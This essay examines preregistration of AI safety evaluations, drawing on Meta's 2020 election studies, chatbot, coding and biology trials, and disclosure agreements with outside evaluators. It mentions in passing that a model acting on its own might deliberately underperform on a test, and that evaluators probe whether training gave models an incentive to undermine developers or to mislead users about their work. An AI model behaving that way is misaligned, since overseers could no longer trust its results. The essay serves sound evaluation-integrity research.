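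The developer starts its plan with its assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review them. One assumption is that a model which can't break into the simulated networks can't break into real ones. This would be false if real companies had weaknesses that the simulations lacked. Another is that the developer's engineers can get the model to perform at least as well as a criminal could. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify this for misuse, since its engineers can retrain the model and remove its safeguards while the public can't. They see no current way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately do badly on a test. The developer therefore limits its claim to misuse.

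The plan sets the threshold at one break-in per ten attempts and explains that, at that rate, an attacker who tried seven similar networks would have about an even chance of getting into at least one. Anyone who thinks this threshold is too high can object before there are any results.

For elicitation, two engineers will spend three weeks working with a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. They will try three named sets of software tools on the practice networks and keep the best set. Before they use the 200 test networks, they will deposit the final prompts and settings as a dated addition to the plan. This fills the gap in the AI Security Institute's approach, because the developer can't adjust the prompts after seeing test results without departing from the plan.

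The engineers will also test their methods on an older model, which outside experts have already induced to break into 12 of the 30 practice networks. If the engineers can't get it to break into at least nine, a low score for the new model won't count as evidence.

The model then gets one attempt of up to four hours at each of 100 randomly chosen networks. If a simulated network crashes before the model's first move, the engineers may restart it once. All other attempts count, and refusals count as failures. The developer also registers what it will do with each possible result.

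| Result | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 break-ins in 100 attempts | Below the threshold | This test does not block release |
| 5–9 in 100 | Unclear | Test the other 100 networks |
| 12 or fewer in all 200 | Below the threshold | This test does not block release |
| 10 or more in 100, or 13 or more in all 200 | Dangerous capability not ruled out | No release until stronger safeguards pass their own registered test |
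| Failed check on the older model, more than five refusals, or test unfinished | No conclusion | Release waits, and the company can't cite the test as evidence of safety |

The table also contains the stopping rule, under which testing always ends at 100 or 200 attempts. Without that limit, the developer could keep adding networks and stop as soon as the total looked good. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% has less than a 5% chance of passing. A model with a 3% rate passes 99% of the time and one with a 5% rate passes 81% of the time, so this caution causes some false alarms.

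If the company replaces the model ten days before release, it files a dated amendment that identifies the new version, gives the reason for the change and says whether anyone had seen results for the old one. The new version is tested on the same networks with the same prompts. This is fair only if nobody has used the old version's attempts to train the new one or adjust the prompts. The final report includes the results for both versions, because a company that kept replacing failed versions could eventually pass by luck. If the company changes only its filters, it doesn't need to repeat the test, because the test ran without them.

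The AI Security Institute also wants to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold, but in 2024 it described this as an eventual goal. A developer could register the table and then ignore it. If the developer published the result, outsiders would know that it had ignored the table.

### Red teaming and short deadlines

Red teamers can't list their attacks in advance, because they often choose the next one based on how the model responded to the last. Carro and colleagues applied PREP-Eval after the fact to a 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues built an automatic generator of prompts that would lead GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to make false statements. In this reconstruction, success meant raising the share of false statements from 30% to more than 70% with a varied set of prompts.

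The generator reached 74%. But Casper and colleagues did not measure variety, and most of the prompts concerned a few political topics, so Carro and colleagues doubted that the study had met its goal for variety. Registering a plan would have required Casper and colleagues to state how much variety was enough. They also based the 74% figure on only 100 prompts and gave no margin of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could have been below the target.

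Casper and colleagues trained another generator using ChatGPT's judgments of truth instead of people's. It scored 76% on its own measure, but it had mostly learned to produce toxic text or nonsense. If a plan had registered only a target score, this result would have counted as a success. Evaluators therefore also need to register how they will check that the score measures what they intend, for example by having people read a random sample of the answers.

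The more open-ended the red teaming, the less of it a developer can register in advance. The AI Security Institute uses two approaches. In one, experts test whether a model will help with specified steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. A developer could register the scenarios, the number of experts, their hours and a scale for the severity of what they find. In the other, experts start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The developer could still register the number of experts, their hours and the severity scale. If the experts found a new kind of attack, the developer could register a follow-up test with fresh prompts to measure how often it works.

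Carro and colleagues say PREP-Eval may be counterproductive when time is very short or for routine tests with settled methods. The paperwork is a fair concern, but routine tests are the easiest to register. A developer that runs the same test on every new model could file one standing plan and afterwards register only the changes. It would then have little to write at release time, and it couldn't quietly skip the test for a model that seemed likely to fail. Once the test became too easy for new models, the developer would have to replace it, and it should register the replacement before seeing the next model's results.

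The AI Security Institute also deals with deadlines by preparing early. It has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, which is available sooner and resembles the one the company will release. The institute says nobody yet knows how to define "sufficiently similar". A developer using a proxy would need to register which differences between the two models would require a new test. Otherwise the developer could call the models similar if the proxy passed and different if the proxy failed.

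### Publishing a plan without leaking the test

Publishing every prompt in a plan could spoil the test, since the prompts might end up in a model's training data. In biology or hacking, the prompts could also suggest methods to criminals. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, is a useful guide to what a company could publish. The forum drew up the tiers with its member companies and outside experts. They cover reports of finished biological tests and don't mention registration, but a developer could divide a plan into similar tiers.

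Under these guidelines, developers can generally publish the research question, broad method, type of participants, analysis method and main findings. They should share detailed methods and full accounts of how an attack might happen only with trusted experts and government agencies. Specific weaknesses and private test questions should stay with the developer and the few others who need them. Experts disagreed about how much to disclose about elicitation, but the forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on it. In the worked plan, the developer could therefore publish everything in the table and the length of elicitation (three weeks), but seal the networks and the prompts.

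The guidelines would undermine registration by letting what a developer publishes depend on the result for several items, including the models tested and the main findings. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level, whereas some experts want it to publish more if it claims the model lacks the capability. There are good security reasons for this difference, but a company could use them as an excuse to say less about bad results. It could limit the problem by registering in advance which details it would publish for each possible result. The forum also suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A company could set a similar deadline for unsealing its registered plan.

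While the plan is sealed, the developer can prove that it exists by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 produces a string that can be written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the plan produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write another plan that produces the same string.

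The developer adds a long random code to the plan, so that outsiders can't guess the text and check their guess against the hash. It then computes the hash of the plan and code together and publishes it where it can't be altered later, such as in a public registry. When the developer releases the plan and the code, anyone can run the same program on them and check whether the result matches the published hash.

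A match proves that the plan existed when the developer published the hash, but not that it was the only plan. The developer in the worked example could deposit 20 plans that differed only in their thresholds, from 1% to 20%. If the model then broke into 12% of the networks, the developer could reveal the plan with a threshold of 20% and leave the rest sealed. Readers couldn't tell from the hashes that the other plans concerned the same test.

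The number of deposits therefore has to be public too. A registry could number each company's deposits and require a short public summary with each one, naming the model and the risk. Readers would then notice 20 plans for the same test. Each deposit would need a date by which the company must open it, and readers could treat one still unopened after that date as a missing study. A company could still make extra deposits elsewhere, so it should name a single registry in advance, and readers should give no credit to plans from any other.

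Sealing a plan also prevents anyone outside the company from objecting to a vague outcome or a weak elicitation effort in time to fix it. Carro and colleagues' option of sharing the plan with a trusted outsider would help. A government institute or review board could read the full plan before the test, and the public could later use the hash to confirm that the company had released the same document.

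### Runs before registration

All of this assumes that the developer registers the plan before it knows the results. Because the developer has the model, the networks and the computers, it could run the whole test first, see 12 break-ins in 100 attempts, raise the threshold to 20% and then register the plan. It could repeat the test afterwards and report a result below the registered threshold.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this objection to technology companies' registered studies. It also applies to registered reports, because the company can look at the data before deciding whether to submit a plan to a journal.

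Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from social media. Facebook employees, for example, published a study showing that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Hate speech had peaked and declined on all platforms during that period, so it might have fallen anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, although the company has presumably tried many. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban was Facebook's first attempt to reduce hate speech or the first that seemed to work. They would have the same difficulty with an AI developer's report on a new safeguard.

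Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals require approval from an independent ethics board, and perhaps registration, for all research on people by technology companies. Journals now often waive the ethics approval for industry studies. The boards' records would show how many studies companies had attempted, which would make it harder to run an uplift study in secret. The proposal wouldn't cover tests that involve only a model, or studies that a company never sends to a journal.

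A company's computers could automatically log every evaluation run on every version of a model, including pilots and failures. Each entry would contain the previous entry's hash, so deleting or changing one would break the chain. If the company published the latest hash every day, it couldn't rewrite the log later without an auditor noticing. The auditor could then count how often the company had run a test before registering it.

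A log misses any run made outside the logging system. An engineer could copy the model to an unmonitored computer, or type the test prompts into an ordinary chat window. To prevent this, the company would have to route all access to the model through the logging system, and someone from outside, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to check that it did. Vaccaro encourages researchers to keep full records of inputs and outputs, but mainly so that others can check the reported experiment. Using such records to expose abandoned runs is only a proposal.

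Another possible remedy is to have an outside organisation keep the test items. In the worked example, it would build the 200 networks and give the developer only the 30 practice ones. The developer could rehearse as often as it liked without learning its exact score before registering. The AI Security Institute already avoids revealing its full methods to the companies whose models it tests. It says evaluators may need guarantees that a company won't log their tests, since a company that recorded the questions could use them next time. For tests that developers run themselves, outside custody is also only a proposal, and it would be expensive because the outside organisation would have to build new networks for the next model once the developer had seen the old ones.

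Registering a plan before getting access to the model gives the strongest protection, because nobody can test a model they don't have. The AI Security Institute already works in roughly this order, though it finalizes its prompts later and doesn't say that it publishes its plans. An outside evaluator could go further and publish a hash of its plan before the developer hands over the model. This would work only if the developer confirmed the handover date and the evaluator had not had earlier access to a similar version.

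A developer always has access to its own model, but it could register its plan before the final version exists, though this is only a proposal. The company could still use earlier versions' scores to choose a lenient threshold, and outsiders would need to see its training records to confirm that the plan came first.

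## Company studies that were registered in advance

In 2020 Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the US presidential election, following plans the researchers had registered beforehand. These studies are the most closely examined precedent for registration inside a technology company, because an independent observer followed the work for three years and critics later re-examined the results. Some studies of AI models have since used registration on a much smaller scale.

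### Who controlled the election studies

Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the project. They could choose their own team, but only from researchers who had already taken part in a data-sharing programme with Meta, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. The team and Meta's researchers designed the experiments together. Meta paid for them, and its staff handled the raw data.

According to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of each paper, and Meta could not block any result from being published. The academics took no pay for the project, although nine of those on this paper declared other financial ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

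For their registered experiment, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest $25 each to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

Allcott and colleagues registered their plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts. An opening survey had just finished, but there was no data yet on how leaving Facebook affected people. The plan specified the main and secondary outcomes, the subgroups, the statistical model and the treatment of missing data, and included empty versions of the main tables. The researchers updated it on 3 November, the day before the first follow-up survey began. They report making only clarifications and minor changes after that, which they list in an appendix.

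Another study in the project followed its plan less closely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that it disclosed about three dozen departures. Researchers are supposed to disclose changes to a preregistered plan, but a reader would need a lot of time to judge whether so many were all harmless.

### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments, and researchers have published more since.

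| What researchers changed | Effect on what people saw, did or knew | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's ranking | More untrustworthy content | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| No reshared posts | Fewer untrustworthy posts, but less political news and knowledge | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | More engagement with the like-minded posts that remained | No detectable effect on polarisation |
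| Account deactivated for six weeks | Less online political activity, and less knowledge of the news among Facebook users | Close to zero |
| No political adverts for six weeks | No detectable effect on knowledge or turnout | No detectable effect |
| Far fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | Exposure down by about 70% | No measurable effect |

The Columbia Journalism Review summarises the second and third experiments. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the advert experiment, which covered more than 60,000 users. The last row comes from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, published in 2026, almost six years after the election.

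Many of these are null results, and some are strong. The deactivation experiment's samples were large enough for its 95% confidence intervals to rule out an effect on people's political opinions larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

The experiments tested only short changes. Allcott and colleagues could estimate the effect of about five weeks away from Facebook, for people willing to leave, while everyone around them kept using it. If years of use had made someone more partisan, five weeks off might not reverse it. Registration doesn't remove this limit, because researchers can commit in advance to a test that is unlikely to find the harm.

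Meta had promised not to block results, but the promise had no effective deadline, which makes it hard to tell whether a missing paper is delayed or suppressed. In mid-2024, critics complained in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* that only one more of the 16 promised papers had appeared since the first four. Papers that merge several sources of data take longer, and nothing in the record shows that anyone held up an unwelcome finding.

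### The observer's verdict

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed researchers and Meta staff, and read drafts, emails and peer reviews. He published his verdict in *Science* in 2023 as "Independence by permission" and explained it to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

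Wagner called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. According to a press summary in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, he found that Meta had mostly kept its promises. Yet he concluded that the project was not a model for future work between companies and universities. The academics were independent because Meta allowed it, and Meta set the limits.

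He gave several examples. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it turned down new platform features that the academics wanted to test. Outside researchers never had the raw data on their own computers, but they could check the code and watch by screen share while Meta's staff ran it. The academics could have got direct access by becoming temporary Meta employees, as others have done, but they thought that would compromise them more.

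The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

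Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to this order. As a result, the public first heard about mostly null results, and headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

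Meta encouraged that reading. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Both Wagner and *Science* thought he had overstated the findings. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the outside researchers had full independence. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics' announcement, gave equal weight to another conclusion, that algorithms strongly influence what people experience on the platforms.

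### Sixty-three changes to the feed

The most serious criticism came a year later and concerned the experiment on feed ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The algorithmic feed contained a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content, which made the algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

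Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, some of which pushed unreliable news down the feed. Guess and colleagues didn't report these measures in their paper. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after election day.

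As a rough calculation, suppose the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the newest-first feed. Without the measures, the algorithmic feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% less. The real correction is probably smaller, since only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell after the drop began. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. On these figures, the algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the measured difference was partly due to emergency measures that Meta later switched off.

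Outsiders can make little more than a rough calculation because Meta has not published the full list of measures. Jackson (2024) describes 12 of them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. For example, Facebook demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud until 30 November. It dropped some measures against likely hate speech in early December. The researchers' comparison feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment.

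*Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their results but said they might have been different under another ranking system. Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and stood by Clegg's statements. *Science* published an editorial saying the changes might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

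Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret and compare them to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. That goes further than the evidence, because the election crisis gave Meta an obvious reason to act that had nothing to do with the study, and the press had reported on its emergency plans in October 2020. If Meta told the researchers about the measures, they share responsibility for leaving them out of the paper. Either way, peer reviewers and readers lacked information they needed.

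The registered plan couldn't prevent this because it covered only what the researchers would do, which left Meta free to change the product they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register significant changes to their algorithms, and warn that a company could improve its behaviour while it knows that researchers are watching. Similarly, an AI developer that supplies a chatbot for a four-week trial might update the model or tighten its filters in the second week, for good reasons or bad ones. A registration for such a trial would need to commit the company to freezing the product, or at least to publishing a dated log of every change with the results.

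### One threshold for benefits, another for harms

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also allege, comparing papers published over more than a decade, that Meta's research has used looser standards of evidence for benefits than for harms. A 2010 study by Facebook researchers counted benefits to users' wellbeing as significant at a threshold of 10% (p < 0.1). Studies crediting Facebook with raising voter turnout used the usual 5%. The 2020 election studies, which looked for damage to democracy, used stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once.

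Their main example comes from the deactivation experiment, in which Allcott and colleagues scored each person's vote as 1 for Trump, −1 for Biden and 0 for anyone else or no vote. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 2.6% of Trump voters staying at home or 1.3% of them switching to Biden. The ordinary p-value was 0.015, and the corrected q-value was 0.076. The plan required a q-value below 0.05. Researchers who follow that rule can expect no more than about 5% of the effects they announce to be false. The vote result missed the threshold, so the paper did not call it significant.

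The effect on votes would have counted as significant under the standard used in the turnout studies. So would another main result that Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't mention. People who left Facebook became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.031 standard deviations (p = 0.049, q = 0.189). Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that this hostility has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States, so the effect would equal about a year and a half of growth. With a looser threshold, they could have reported as their main finding that quitting Facebook changes votes and reduces polarisation.

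The comparison shows that readers can't simply add up the results reported as significant in Meta's studies, but it is much weaker as evidence of manipulation. Different people wrote the papers, and the earliest appeared ten years before the election project. The academics, who had the final say, fixed the stricter threshold before they had any results, and a study with many outcomes needs some correction. They also reported the vote result in the paper's abstract and gave both the p-value and the q-value, which allowed Bak-Coleman and colleagues to make their argument.

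Corrections that protect against false alarms also make real harms easier to miss, so even a strict threshold chosen in good faith can favour the company. Registration at least puts the choice of threshold on record, and a company that registered all its studies could use the same rule for benefits and harms.

### Registered reports with Meta's data

Meta has also tried registered reports. It is working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, to give selected research teams data on teenagers' use of its platform. The Center also runs the registry where Allcott and colleagues deposited their plan.

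This arrangement has an advantage over a registered report that a company writes alone, because outside researchers can submit the final manuscript whether or not Meta likes the results.

Meta still decides what data the researchers get. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, critics of the programme, report that four teams will take part and may not request the specific content that teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. Minors' data raises real privacy concerns, but Meta's internal research had found that content was part of the problem. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw on the platform, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. A study that measures only how long and how often teenagers use the platform could honestly report no effect and still miss the one that Meta had already seen. The journal's guarantee would then ensure that this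 reassuring null result was published.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking, before they accept a plan, which data the company has refused to share. With any refusal on the record, readers would know how far to trust a null result.

### Chatbots and loneliness

The best-known registered study of a chatbot's effects on its users came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. OpenAI described the trial as preregistered and approved by an ethics board. Its employees co-wrote the paper, so the study was not an outside audit.

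The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Participants typed to ChatGPT, spoke to a version with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more engaging voice. In each of these three conditions, they had personal conversations, impersonal ones, or conversations on any subject they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

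The most widely quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. It did not come from comparing the experimental groups. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The voice versions seemed to do better than text at first, but that advantage faded among heavy users, a result that also depends partly on how much people chose to talk.

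Every group in the trial also used ChatGPT, so it could compare ways of using the chatbot but could not show whether using it at all made people lonelier, which many readers would consider the obvious question. The researchers may have had good reasons for this design, since they wanted to know which features matter. But someone who knew only that OpenAI had taken part in a registered trial of ChatGPT and loneliness could easily assume that the trial had tested this question.

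OpenAI published the trial with a companion analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders can repeat the trial by recruiting another thousand people, but they can't repeat the companion analysis because only OpenAI has the conversations.

### Learning to code with AI

Anthropic's registered experiment produced a clearer result, and one less favorable to AI companies. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

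The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, a statistically significant difference. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, published the finding that AI use reduced learning without clearly increasing speed.

Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. The study is therefore some evidence that a developer can register a study and release an unfavourable result without an outside university or research institute to insist on it. The harm to Anthropic was limited, though, because the assistant in the experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The result was bad news for AI coding tools in general rather than for Claude in particular.

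The paper also shows why researchers should report their pilots. Shen and Tamkin ran four before the main study. In the early ones, many people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed how they recruited. Without that explanation, a reader who learned of the pilots might suspect that the researchers had kept trying until they got a result.

Alongside the confirmatory result is a milder exploratory one. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users at work and grouped them into six styles of use. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. This finding is plausible, and welcome to a company that sells an assistant, because it suggests that customers can avoid the problem by using the product well. But some of the six groups had only two or three people, so the finding should carry much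 less weight than the comparison between the two halves of the sample.

Even that comparison is based on few people. A study with 26 people in each group would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 43% of the time. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true loss may be less than 17 points.

### A biology trial with few successes

The registered study closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation is the uplift trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. In most uplift studies, participants write plans or answer questions instead. One group of novices could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

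Active Site, a research group outside the AI companies, ran the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund it. The researchers registered their plan, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, so a company could truthfully say that a registered, randomised trial had found no uplift on its main outcome.

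With only nine successes in total, however, the trial had little chance of finding one. Suppose AI really did double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of this size would be

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference would have to be about 9.5 points, but the expected difference is only 6.6. By luck, the observed difference would be large enough about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of such trials, researchers would report no significant difference although AI had doubled the number of novices who succeeded.

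If five people in the internet group succeeded, 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have made novices anywhere from one-fifth to nearly three times as likely to succeed. This null result therefore doesn't establish that there was no uplift. It is far weaker evidence of no effect than the null results from the Facebook experiments, although both were reported as finding no significant difference.

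The paper's other results suggest some uplift. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

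Hong and colleagues reported the registered outcome first and labelled the combined model as post hoc, meaning that they chose it after the trial. Registration is meant to produce this kind of reporting. The trial would have looked like a warning if they had put the 1.4 figure in the headline and the main outcome in an appendix, or reassuring if they had left the figure out.

But the exploratory estimate shouldn't be ignored just because nobody had planned the analysis. A drug company that wants to claim a benefit should have to prove it on the outcome it registered. When the question is whether a model could help someone make a virus, though, caution is a reason to take a suggestive result seriously. The sensible response is to register the combined measure as the main outcome of a larger trial and to use newer models, since these results apply only to the ones available in mid-2025.

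Completing the whole sequence was a reasonable choice of main outcome because it matters most for the threat. But it was so hard that almost nobody in either group managed it, which left little room to see a difference. A developer hoping for a null result could deliberately pick an outcome like that, register it publicly and follow the plan exactly. Reviewers can catch the problem only if the plan states what success rate the researchers expect without AI and how large an increase the trial could detect.

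### Why these studies are unlike most safety tests

All these studies involve human participants, which makes them much harder to repeat quietly than an automated test of a model. In the deactivation experiment, paying participants to stay off Facebook and Instagram could alone have cost about $2 million, and ethics boards, survey firms and thousands of participants knew about the study.

Most of these studies also had outside partners who were used to registering their work, often from fields such as psychology and economics, where journals increasingly expect a plan. Allcott and colleagues would have registered an experiment like theirs whoever had paid for it. Only Anthropic's coding experiment lacked such partners, but it too was a conventional psychology-style experiment that the researchers wrote up as a paper. The researchers who test a model for deception or hacking before its release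 are mostly employees writing a system card to a deadline, and they don't have to submit it to a journal.

The subjects also differ. Polarisation, loneliness and learning are effects on people that take weeks or years to appear, and a company can usually publish studies of them without delaying a product. A failed safeguard test might delay a launch. None of these examples shows what a developer would do if a registered plan committed it to publish such a failure in the week before release.

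Studies that test only models can also be registered in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discussed earlier, had no human participants and registered its margin and main analyses. But such tests lack someone outside the company who knows that a study has begun and has the right to publish it when it ends. In the election project, Stroud, Tucker and their colleagues had that right in writing, and they still had to rely on Meta for the data and for an account of what it was doing to the feed.

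## Promises to publish and who can enforce them

Meta promised in writing that it would not block the results of the academics who ran the Facebook election experiments. AI developers have rarely made such a promise about tests of their own models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies and agreed to terms on what the evaluators could publish. California, New York and the European Union have drawn up reporting rules for developers. These agreements and rules differ in what they require and who could enforce them.

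### What a promise has to settle

If the developer in the hacking example announced that it was "committed to publishing its safety research", it could keep that promise by publishing one study a year. An enforceable promise would have to specify which studies it covers, when the results are due, who decides whether a report is published, what the company may cut, whether readers are told about the cuts, and what happens if the company breaks the promise.

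Whether a promise to publish covers a study should depend on facts fixed before the results exist, such as whether the study has a registered plan, and not on anything the company can change afterwards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week assessment at OpenAI. It discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep an unreleased product secret. But if a company tested a model, found it dangerous and cancelled the release, a rule like this would keep the worst result private permanently. Delaying publication would protect the product almost as well as a ban.

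The deadline for publication should run from the end of data collection, because a company can move a release date. It also needs an outer limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but without a limit, a company could postpone the report by fixing the problem slowly. A better clause might make results due three months after the last test run and allow one extension of up to 90 days for an unfixed vulnerability. If testing ended on 1 March, the report would then appear by 30 August at the latest.

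Companies had different degrees of control over two 2026 reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the participating companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as a notice and not as a request for approval, though it still corrected small errors and added information they supplied. A company whose approval is required can stop publication by not answering, whereas a report that requires only notice comes out unless someone finds a good reason to change it.

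Before either knows the results, the company and the evaluator should agree on what may be cut. Readers should also be told when something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. METR's risk report included statements summarising its redactions, but METR says it removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without qualifying those statements or adding a note. These cuts were presumably minor, but a reader who sees no warning still can't assume the evidence is complete.

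The hardest part of a promise to publish is providing a remedy if the company breaks it. An ordinary reader will struggle to sue over a promise on a company's website. A contract gives the evaluator a better legal claim, but an evaluator who sues a developer is unlikely to be invited back. The contract could avoid this problem by allowing the evaluator to publish its full report, apart from hazardous details, if the company misses the publication deadline. If a public registry showed which studies were overdue, readers could also treat an overdue study as bad news.

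### Hazards and trade secrets

Companies give two main reasons for withholding parts of a safety study. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power or training.

Hazards justify withholding some details of a problem, but usually not its existence. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* usefully distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon be used by attackers to do concrete harm, and has a feasible, specific technical fix. Transluce generally reports such vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks that work on almost any subject, to the developer before telling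 the public. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall outside this category.

By this standard, a developer could delay publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a weapon. It would have a much weaker case for hiding a finding that its chatbot flatters users or misleads them about the work it has done, since publishing it wouldn't give criminals a new tool.

The requirement for a feasible fix creates difficulty when testers discover a dangerous capability that the developer doesn't know how to remove. Waiting for a fix would suppress the finding indefinitely, while publishing the testers' method might help an attacker. The developer could instead disclose that the model has the capability but seal the method. This would tell attackers which model to try, which is a real drawback, but customers and governments also need to know about the capability.

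Trade secrets can be hard to separate from safety findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. In its assessment at OpenAI, for example, Apollo Research wants to test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions. The natural evidence is the training data and the rewards the models received, which are also among the things competitors would most like to see.

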